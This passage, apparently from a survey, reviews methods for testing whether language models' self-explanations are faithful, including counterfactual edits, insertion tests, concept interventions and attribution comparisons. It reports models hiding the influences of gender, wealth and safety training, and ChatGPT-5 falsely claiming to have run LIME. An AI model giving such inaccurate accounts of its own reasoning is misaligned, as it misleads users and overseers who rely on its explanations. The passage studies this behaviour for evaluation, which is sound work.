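Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. They checked each edit both in a new conversation and in the original one to measure how much the choice matters.

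In one of their examples, a Llama model solved a word problem about a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, 2 more pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. The model correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a new conversation. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

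For the four larger models, these were the percentages of valid edits on such math problems and on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 invented yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan:

| Model | Math, new conversation | Math, same conversation | Decisions, new conversation | Decisions, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 61 | 90 | 77 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 86 | 84 | 90 |
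| Gemma 2 27B | 6 | 85 | 84 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3 | 54 | 84 | 66 |

The edits were the same in both conversations, so better edits can't explain the higher scores on math. A model that can see the request for an answer of 25 can simply reply "25". A tester who checked Mistral's edits only in the original conversation would have reported 86 percent validity, even though none of them worked when the model read the problem in a new conversation.

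Keeping the conversation didn't always raise validity. On DiscrimEval, it lowered validity for three of these four models, possibly because a model sometimes repeats its original decision instead of giving the one the edit was meant to produce. Whether validity rises or falls, the result depends on earlier conversation that won't be there when a real applicant submits a revised application.

The low scores on math in new conversations reflect the difficulty of the task as well as poor self-knowledge. The researchers asked for the final number without any working, and a model has to do the arithmetic correctly twice, once to design the new problem and once to solve it. An error in either calculation could make the edit fail. The edit must also produce one exact number, while an edit to a yes-or-no decision only has to reverse it.

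Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that models with similar success rates could change very different amounts of text. On DiscrimEval, Mistral 7B and Mistral Small 24B had nearly equal validity (86 and 84 percent), but the smaller model's valid edits changed 32 percent of the text on average, compared with 14 percent for the larger model's. The researchers tried to keep edits small by having the model first name the words behind its answer and then change only those. This had inconsistent effects on validity, which fell from 90 to 47 percent for Llama 3.3 70B on DiscrimEval but rose from 23 to 72 percent for Gemma 2 27B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

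### Larger models and human rationales

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) examined model size more systematically, with four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues used film reviews and e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI dataset of sentence pairs. Their "faithfulness" measure is the same as validity, the share of edits that change the model's answer.

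They also added a measure of whether models edit the words that people consider important. Human annotators had already marked the words that justified the correct label. The measure is the share of a model's changes that fall on marked words:

overlap = changes to marked words / all changes

If a model changes four words and annotators had marked three of them, its overlap is 0.75. These are the results for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three kinds of prompt:

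| Task | Models | Validity, smallest to largest | Overlap, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3, 1B to 70B | 4% to 89% | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 72B | 12% to 87% | 0.30 to 0.58 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3, 1B to 70B | 20% to 88% | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 72B | 51% to 94% | 0.34 to 0.50 |

With each doubling in model size, the share of valid edits rose by about 12 percentage points. That can't continue for long, since the largest models are already near 90 percent. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often, but in their table for the simple prompt, the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. The two sets of results are therefore closer than their text suggests.

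Prompting had less consistent effects. Letting the model see its original answer while it wrote the edit gave the highest validity in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. This differs from the leak in the math problems because the answer and the edit shared a conversation but the final check did not. Having the model first name the important words gave the closest edits in 15 of the 20 combinations and the highest overlap in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also lowered validity, but their figures show validity rising in 11 combinations and falling in 9 compared with the plain prompt. The three largest Qwen models need this step least, and it seems to help them least, since validity fell in all six of their results.

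As with lists of important words, agreement with human annotators doesn't show that a model edited the words it had relied on.

The largest models in this study made edits that were both valid and close to the original text, which seems to contradict the trade-off. This is probably because of how closeness is measured in text. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review changes few characters, but it takes the review from clearly negative to clearly positive, past any borderline wording. In a table, the same kind of edit would count as a large overshoot. A model can therefore score well on closeness in text even if it can't locate its own decision boundary.

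### Valid edits without self-knowledge

A model can write a valid edit by producing a typical example of the other class. When o3 had to make a house cost over $1.5 million, 46 percent of the time it returned the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Llama 3.3 70B often turned a low earner into someone aged 30 to 50 with a bachelor's degree. Almost any model would classify that house as expensive and that person as well paid, so these edits can be valid without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote them.

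Swapping in another model's edits, like swapping explanations, would show whether the model's own edits have any advantage. In the invented loan case, any model could guess that 5,000 a month is enough. It would be much harder to guess 2,600 for this bank and 3,100 for another bank with a different threshold.

An edit can also be valid because of a change that the reader overlooks. If the original invented bank model, with its hidden rule about postcodes, proposes a higher income and a new address, the edit will work because of the new postcode, but the applicant may conclude that the income made the difference. The tester can find the cause by undoing one change at a time and resubmitting the application.

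The smallest valid edit is not always the most useful. Mayne notes that someone who wants a rough idea of which inputs lead to a different answer may not want it. Since Llama's answers varied near its boundary, an applicant who barely reaches the threshold might be accepted on one run and refused on the next. For that applicant, an edit to 2,800 could be better advice than an edit to 2,600, even though it scores worse on minimality.

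## Changing the input and seeing whether the explanation mentions it

When a model lists important words or proposes an edit, its output determines what the tester checks. If the model never mentions postcodes, the tester may not think to change one. Testers can avoid this by inserting something of their own choosing into the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the insertion.

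*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for free-text explanations. In one example, a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neither" and explained that not all men are tall. The researchers then changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit". The model switched to "contradiction", presumably because the suit was black, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person". This explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

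In the invented loan case, suppose the application says that the applicant lives in a flat. The tester changes this to "a suburban flat", and the model now approves the loan. The model's explanation passes the test if it mentions the suburban flat and fails if it mentions only the applicant's steady job.

Atanasova and colleagues looked for insertions that would change the answer in two ways. One was to put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The other was to train a second model, the editor, to write short insertions that would lead to a different answer. They tested four systems built on T5, using e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense problems. In CoS-E the system answers multiple-choice questions, and in ComVE it picks which of two sentences violates common sense. With both kinds of insertion combined, the four systems had these results:

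| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation left it out | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column doesn't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The researchers tried several words in several places in each input, and they note that trying more could uncover more failures. These systems were also small and had learned to explain by imitating human explanations, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

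The same researchers also tested explanations by turning them back into inputs. One system had explained an answer of "neither" by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, and it answered that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicting its explanation. They found such failures for 8 to 10 percent of e-SNLI inputs and 23 to 40 percent of ComVE inputs. This test works only where explanations have a predictable form, and even on e-SNLI the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs.

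### Explanations that mention everything

A model can always pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation then contains the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that such an explanation is useless because it doesn't distinguish the factors that mattered from those that didn't. They argue that a test should check whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence.

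They also objected to counting only insertions that change the answer. An insertion that raises the probability of an answer from 49 to 51 percent may change which answer is most likely, while one that raises it from 1 to 49 percent may not, although its effect is much larger. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure how far an insertion shifts the probabilities of all the possible answers:

shift = ½ × sum of |new probability − old probability| over all answers

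If an insertion lowers the invented loan model's refusal probability from 0.90 to 0.55, the approval probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The shift is half the sum of the two changes, ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, even though the model still refuses the loan.

Their test, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), calculates the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. If *p* is the share of insertions that the explanations mention, then:

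CCT = [(average shift when mentioned − average shift when not mentioned) / standard deviation of the shifts] × √[p(1 − p)]

A negative score means that explanations favor the less influential words. Suppose a tester makes four separate insertions in the invented loan application:

| Invented insertion | Refusal probability before | Refusal probability after | Shift | Does the explanation mention it? |
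|---|---|---|---|---|
| "suburban" flat | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Yes |
| "permanent" job | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | No |
| "small" loan | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Yes |
| "brown" dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | No |

The original test uses only "suburban", the one insertion that changes the decision. Since the explanation mentions it, the model gets a perfect score. The CCT also uses the other three insertions. The average shift is 0.325 for the words that the explanations mention and 0.175 for the others, and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the CCT is (0.15 / 0.242) × 0.5 = 0.31. The score is low because the model left out "permanent" and mentioned "small".

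Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2. These are the results for its 70-billion-parameter version when it answered before explaining. ECQA is another set of multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Dataset | Answer-changing insertions the explanation left out | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24% | 0.08 |
| e-SNLI | 29% | 0.41 |
| ComVE | 70% | 0.17 |

ECQA has the best result on the original test and the worst on the CCT. Llama 2's explanations for ECQA tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they often contained the inserted word whether or not it had affected the model's answer. The researchers had shown Llama 2 human-written explanations as examples, and they warn that such examples can affect faithfulness as much as the choice of model. The low CCT score on ECQA may therefore partly reflect how people wrote explanations for that dataset.

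### Phi-CCT

The CCT requires the probability of each answer, which companies often don't reveal. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler version, Phi-CCT, that needs only the model's written output. Phi-CCT records whether each insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, then calculates the correlation between the two.

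Suppose a tester makes 200 insertions in invented loan applications:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Decision stays the same | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

To find the correlation, the tester multiplies the two cells where the explanation matches the model's behavior, subtracts the product of the two where it doesn't, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

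Phi-CCT = (10 × 162 − 10 × 18) / √(20 × 180 × 28 × 172) = 1,440 / 4,164 ≈ 0.35

The explanations mention half of the insertions that changed the decision and a tenth of those that didn't, so they carry information about what affected it. But only 10 of the 28 insertions they mention changed the decision, so a reader who assumed that every mentioned word was decisive would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

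If the explanations mentioned all 200 insertions, or none of them, the numerator and denominator would both be 0 and the correlation would be undefined. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* treats both cases as a correlation of zero, so neither strategy earns any credit. Tests that add a hint to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions using it can have the original loophole if they score only the cases where the hint changed the answer.

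Siegel and colleagues compared the tests on 75 models and found that Phi-CCT accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the CCT, while the original insertion test accounted for only 9 percent. Phi-CCT misses large shifts in probability that leave the answer unchanged, but these were rare because most random insertions hardly affected the probabilities. The researchers also had the models always write the most likely next piece of text, so that random variation between runs would not look like an effect of the insertion.

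A weakness of Phi-CCT is that it depends on how often insertions change the answer. If the invented loan model's explanations always mention 50 percent of the influential insertions and 10 percent of the others, the score still varies widely:

| Invented set of insertions | Share that change the decision | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 0.44 |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 0.35 |
| 20 of 2,000 | 1% | 0.13 |

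When few insertions change the answer, most of the inserted words that explanations mention will have made no difference, even if the explanations mention only a small share of the words that made no difference. This favors short explanations, which mention fewer inserted words overall. On ComVE, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answers of the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and across the three datasets that model seemed more faithful when the researchers asked it to be concise. Scores from different studies may also not be comparable, because the share of insertions that change the answer can differ. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, which also turns the idea behind Phi-CCT into a reward, uses data in which half the insertions change the answer.

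Siegel and colleagues, who found higher scores in larger models, offer another measure that avoids this problem. They ask for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive, and record how often those of each length mention influential insertions and how often they mention other insertions. They combine these rates into a score called F-AUROC, which is 0.5 when explanations mention both kinds equally often and 1 when they distinguish the two kinds perfectly. With a single length of explanation, the score equals (1 + rate for influential insertions − rate for others) / 2, so the invented loan model would get (1 + 0.50 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.70 in every row of the table above.

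### Odd words and missed mentions

Random insertions often produce strange sentences. In one example, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and a Qwen model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. The model first gave "neither" a probability of 99.8 percent, explaining that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8 percent to the answer that he is outdoors, explaining that sweeping the ground implies this. Both explanations cited the sweeping, and the second did not indicate that "greyish" had changed the answer.

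It is less clear what the model should have written. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion may change the answer by shifting the model's attention to other parts of the text. "Greyish" might have led the model to represent the building as seen from outside, and the model might then have actually relied on the sweeping. They still expect an explanation to mention the insertion, because the answer would have been different without it. This requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know what would change the answer, but an explanation that fails it may still correctly describe part of the model's process.

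Failures like this are also weak evidence about ordinary use if such phrases rarely occur. Mayne and colleagues criticize random insertions for producing irrelevant or unnatural inputs. On ComVE, an insertion can even spoil the task by leaving both sentences sensible or both absurd. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural each altered sentence was. In 2024 they kept the top 20 percent, but in 2025 they found that many of these were still very unnatural and kept only the top 5 percent. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) had a GPT model write 20 insertions for each input instead of picking words at random.

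More natural insertions could make the test easier, because a model that writes them may choose words whose relevance is obvious. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding that Jordan "secretly" stayed late could change a model's answer from being helpful to taking credit, and almost anyone explaining the new answer would mention the secrecy. Consistent with this concern, Atanasova and colleagues found that in 10 of 12 comparisons, explanations left out influential random words more often than influential words from the trained editor. They suggest that this was because the random words were rarer in the datasets.

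Testers also have to decide what counts as a mention. Siegel and colleagues search the explanation for the inserted word or another form of it, but this can give wrong results. If "suburban" changes the invented loan model's decision and the model explains that the applicant "lives outside the city center", the search finds no mention, although the explanation reveals the reason. The search would also count "the suburban location is irrelevant" as a mention, even though the model is denying that the location influenced it. A search for a string of letters can also find "old" in "household".

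Some models probably paraphrase the inserted words more often than others. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 cases and found no paraphrases, but their systems wrote short explanations in the style of the training data. A model that writes more freely may paraphrase more. Siegel and colleagues tried having language models judge whether an explanation mentioned the insertion, but early results suggested that this could introduce new errors.

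### Changing whole concepts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed concepts, such as a person's gender or wealth, instead of inserting single words. They did this partly because people and models usually explain decisions in terms of concepts. Another reason was that the insertion test checks the explanation of the altered input, while a user wants to know whether the explanation of the original input is faithful.

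In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations again never mentioned gender, though one now cited her greater life and work experience.

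To look for such cases systematically, Matton and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions, each with one concept changed or removed.
2. The explained model answers the original and each new version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
3. The researchers estimate each concept's causal effect, meaning how much changing it alters the probabilities of the answers.
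4. GPT-4o judges whether each explanation implies that the concept influenced the answer. The share that do is the explanation-implied effect.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in the question.

If P(y) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the change, then:

causal effect = average over all changed versions of the sum of P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)] over all answers

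The causal effect is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and has no upper limit. Suppose the invented loan model refuses the original application with probability 0.90, a version without the postcode with probability 0.35, and a version without the income with probability 0.88. The postcode then has a causal effect of 0.89, and the income has one of 0.002. If the explanations always cite the income and never the postcode, the correlation between the causal effects and how often the explanations cite each input is −1, the lowest possible score.

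Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of these probabilities, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions. They assume that similar concepts have effects of similar size. For example, a language model influenced by gender in one hiring question will probably be influenced by it in others. Pooling makes the estimates more stable but can hide an unusual question by making its result look more like the rest.

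The researchers applied the method to 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. One of the first set describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven temperature, and the model has to decide who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. Its results were:

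| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations described the men's actions as open to interpretation. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. His actions were still as ambiguous, so ambiguity can't have been the only reason GPT-4o had declined to choose. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model not to choose when a question might involve a stereotype. Declining to choose was sensible, but the explanations left out one of the reasons for it.

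The faithfulness score for this question was −0.34, with a 90 percent interval from −0.92 to 0.28. The interval is wide because the question contains only three concepts. In a case like this, the separate effects are more informative than the overall score because they show which influence the explanations left out.

The method also found omissions in explanations of answers to medical questions. In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, is alert on arrival at the hospital, and refuses further treatment and food, and the model has to choose the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. They all cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

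Across all 30 social questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions, the intervals overlap widely, so the scores don't establish a ranking. They also don't show how harmful the omissions are. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than those of GPT-4o, which more often hid the influence of safety training.

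Matton and colleagues asked for reasoning before the answer, so their results are strictly about chain of thought, but the method would work the same way for post-hoc explanations. Siegel and colleagues mention another study that used pairs of altered inputs to test eight models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. It found that the models' explanations left out the influence of gender, race and religion, and also of less expected factors such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

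### Factors that act together

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, which Mayne and colleagues criticize because models may combine factors in complex ways. Suppose another invented loan model refuses only applicants who are both self-employed and renting. The tester starts with an employed homeowner and tries every combination:

| Invented applicant | Decision |
|---|---|
| Employed, owns a home | Approve |
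| Self-employed, owns a home | Approve |
| Employed, rents | Approve |
| Self-employed, rents | Refuse |

Changing both factors reveals the rule, but changing either one alone leaves the decision the same. A researcher who tests only single changes would therefore conclude that neither factor matters, and would give a lower score to an explanation that mentioned them.

As in removal tests, changing one factor at a time misses a factor's influence when either of two factors is enough for a refusal. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that if the input already contains a sufficient reason, their tests count an inserted reason as unimportant, even if the model gives both the same weight.

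Concepts can also be hard to separate. If a tester removes the postcode from a loan application but leaves the street name, the model may still infer the neighborhood, and the postcode will seem to have no effect. Mayne and colleagues tried the method of Matton and colleagues and found that changing one concept while holding the rest fixed can produce impossible cases.

Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once to deal with related ones, but the number of answers needed grows quickly. A question with 10 concepts has 45 possible pairs, so changing each pair together once and collecting 50 answers per version would take 2,250 answers. A bank could reduce that number by testing only the pairs it has reason to suspect, such as postcode and income, and submitting all four combinations of original and changed values for each pair.

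## Comparing a model's account with attribution methods

If a bank doesn't know which factors to suspect, it can test all of them with an attribution method, which calculates how much each part of the input affected the model's output. The method doesn't rely on the model's explanation, so the bank can compare the results with the reasons the model gave.

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values are common methods that remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. They don't need access to the model's internals, but they need an output that can change by degrees, such as the probability of a refusal. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to very small changes in the numbers that represent the input, so outsiders who can only exchange text with a model can't use them.

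### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion removes one factor at a time and scores it by how much the probability of the answer falls. This score equals the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names only that factor.

In the invented loan case, the scores might be:

| Factor removed | Refusal probability before | Refusal probability after | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
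| Income | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Job | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.01 |

The negative score means the job made a refusal slightly less likely. If the model gives low income as its reason for refusing, its account conflicts with the attribution, which points to the postcode.

Like comprehensiveness, occlusion fails when either of two factors is enough for a refusal. The second invented model, for example, refuses people for either their postcode or a low income. Suppose its probability of refusal is 0.90 when the input includes at least one of these reasons and 0.10 when it includes neither. For an applicant with both, all three factors score 0.

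Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by removing every factor in turn until none is left, and repeating the process for every possible order. Each factor gets credit for the drop that follows its own removal:

| Order of removal | Credit to postcode | Credit to income | Credit to job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, income, job | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Postcode, job, income | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
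| Income, postcode, job | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, job, postcode | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Job, postcode, income | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Job, income, postcode | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The postcode and the income share the credit equally, and the values add up to the total drop of 0.80. With three factors, the tester needs the model's output for only eight versions of the application. The number doubles with each extra factor and passes a million at 20 factors, so SHAP, the usual software for this, estimates the values from a sample of orders or combinations.

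LIME removes random groups of factors and fits a linear regression to the resulting outputs. The regression describes the output as a starting value plus a fixed contribution from each factor present, and these contributions are the scores. Versions closer to the original usually count for more in the fit. If all eight versions of the invented application counted equally, LIME would also give the postcode and the income 0.40 each. But the regression would then predict an impossible refusal probability of 1.1 for the full application, because fixed contributions can't represent a rule in which either factor is enough.

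All three methods need more requests than asking the model, which takes at most one extra. Occlusion needs one request for the original and one for each factor, or 19 for an 18-word sentence. The standard LIME software uses 5,000 altered versions by default. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) reduced this to an average of 183 per sentence, but each explanation still took about 20 minutes. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) needed about 440 requests per applicant to estimate SHAP values for loan applications with 21 features.

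The computation that attribution methods need limits how many explanations researchers can check. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) aims to bring models' explanations closer to attributions. It used a LIME-based method to cover tens of thousands of examples. CC-SHAP, an earlier test that compares the attributions for an answer with those for its explanation, had covered only about 100 examples.

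### ChatGPT's scores for words in film reviews

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's own word scores with occlusion and LIME on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT judged whether each sentence was positive or negative, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and gave every word a score from −1 to 1. In "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", for example, it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "offers" and "rare", and 0 to the rest. One prompt asked for the scores before the judgment and another afterward. The researchers couldn't obtain ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used its stated confidence.

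They calculated occlusion and LIME separately for each prompt, because changing the prompt can change the decision. ChatGPT judged 92 percent of the sentences correctly when it didn't explain itself, 88 percent when it explained afterward, and 85 percent when it explained first. An attribution calculated under one prompt may therefore describe a different decision from the one the model explains under another.

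On removal tests, the three sets of scores did about equally well:

| Prompt | Source of scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Judgments changed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Scores first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Scores first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Judgment first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
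| Judgment first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Judgment first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

However, ChatGPT's scores agreed poorly with those from occlusion and LIME, which also agreed poorly with each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that such different scores could do equally well because the tests may be too insensitive to separate good explanations from bad ones, or because all three methods may have missed a much better explanation.

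There is good evidence that the tests were insensitive. ChatGPT's confidence usually took a few round values, and removing one word often didn't change it. The occlusion score was exactly 0 for 82.6 percent of words when ChatGPT gave its scores before its judgment, and for 54.5 percent when it gave its judgment first. ChatGPT rated one sentence about "one of the greatest" family films at 0.90, and still gave it 0.80 when little more than "One of the, movies" remained. When most words in a sentence tie at 0, the order of the tied words is arbitrary, so another method can rank them differently without being wrong.

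ChatGPT's own scores were coarse too. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but each had an average of only 2.72 different scores when ChatGPT gave the scores before its judgment and 5.69 when it gave them after. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training that makes ChatGPT respond as people do, since a person wouldn't rate a word's importance at 0.6423. When they gave it examples with more precise scores, it copied some of them. One example scored "great" at 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a different review. Because that score came from the example, it isn't evidence of how much the word affected ChatGPT's judgment.

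### Newer models on a different task

These results are from 2023, and newer models did worse than attribution methods on another task. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as the same camera, and score the importance of each field or word.

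The researchers removed the highest-scoring parts first and measured how quickly the models' accuracy fell. They summarized the result as the area under the accuracy curve, which is small when accuracy falls quickly. The area was below 0.1 for the attribution methods and 0.13 to 0.32 for the models' own scores.

The attribution methods had an advantage because they compute their scores from the model's responses to altered inputs, the same kind of response the test measures. The test also compares the model's answers with the correct ones. If removing a field corrects a mistake, accuracy rises, and this counts against an explanation that rightly named the field as the cause. Most of the models' original answers were correct, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

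Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, although in several responses it said that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said that it hadn't run the full procedure. Llama named different methods, even for records in the same dataset. None of the models had actually run an attribution method, so scores in a model's answer may look precise without being based on any measurement.

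### Self-explanations and SHAP in lending

In the study of loan applications, AlMarri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B to estimate the probability that real borrowers would repay. They calculated SHAP values for 250 applications. In separate prompts, they asked the models whether each feature, such as annual income, would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

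They then compared each model's own account with its SHAP values for two features. For the lender's detailed risk rating, the two matched in all three models. All three models said that a higher ratio of debt to income made repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its estimate of the chance of repayment. Six comparisons, with one mismatch, are too few to show how often the accounts disagree.

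A follow-up by AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, covered 47 numerical features. Four small models predicted company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial workers' licenses. The researchers correlated each feature's values with its SHAP values and counted the effect as positive above 0.1, negative below −0.1, and neutral in between. They then checked how often the models named the same direction, where random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time:

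| Model | Asked for a direction only | Asked for a direction and a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The researchers suspect that the models answered from associations with words such as "cash" and "profit" in the features' names. They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels when the models make predictions.

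The wording of the question may also have caused some mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, the prompt asked for a feature's "impact" and explained that the positive class was bankruptcy. A model that called the impact of high profits "positive" might have meant good for the company, but the researchers would have counted this as a claim that profits make bankruptcy more likely. In both examples the researchers discuss in detail, a model called a feature's impact positive even though higher values lowered its estimate of the risk of bankruptcy.

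The questions were also about features in general, so the answers don't show whether a model can explain a single decision. The same is true of the weights that Plunkett and colleagues had models report. The SHAP values were rough estimates from four random orders of removal, and the researchers acknowledge that different settings could have changed them. Even these estimates took about 110,000 requests for each combination of model and dataset.

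### Putting attributions into words

Comparisons like these treat the attribution as a standard for judging the model's account. Hong and Roth avoided this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* by turning attributions into sentences and testing them the same way as self-explanations. They measured simulatability gain, counting only exactly correct guesses.

They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which the passages couldn't answer. A method related to SHAP found the sentence and the word in the passage that most affected the model's answer. A template then turned the result into an explanation, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the key sentence. With GPT-5-mini as the predictor, the gains in percentage points were:

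| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Key sentence and key word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Key word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Key sentence and word, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Key sentences helped the predictor far more than post-hoc explanations did, and chains of thought helped most. But this doesn't show that key sentences describe the models' decisions more faithfully, because they also give the predictor information about the passage. Hong and Roth say the predictor reads the passage, but the prompts they print don't include it. If the predictor never saw the passage, a quotation from it could help it answer the new question directly.

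One of their examples fits this interpretation. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed that a model would date the founding of the Office of Eastern Medicine to 1890. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. After reading this, the predictor correctly guessed that the model would give no answer. This information about the passage would have helped it predict any model that read carefully.

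To estimate how much of the gain comes from such information, Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model. Chains of thought from other models produced 79 to 98 percent of the gain that came from the predicted model's own. For Llama, the gain was 24.0 points with its own chain of thought, 22.8 with Qwen's and 19.0 with Mistral's. A model's own chain of thought was always the most useful, but most of its value came from information that another model could supply. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result when they swapped explanations between models.

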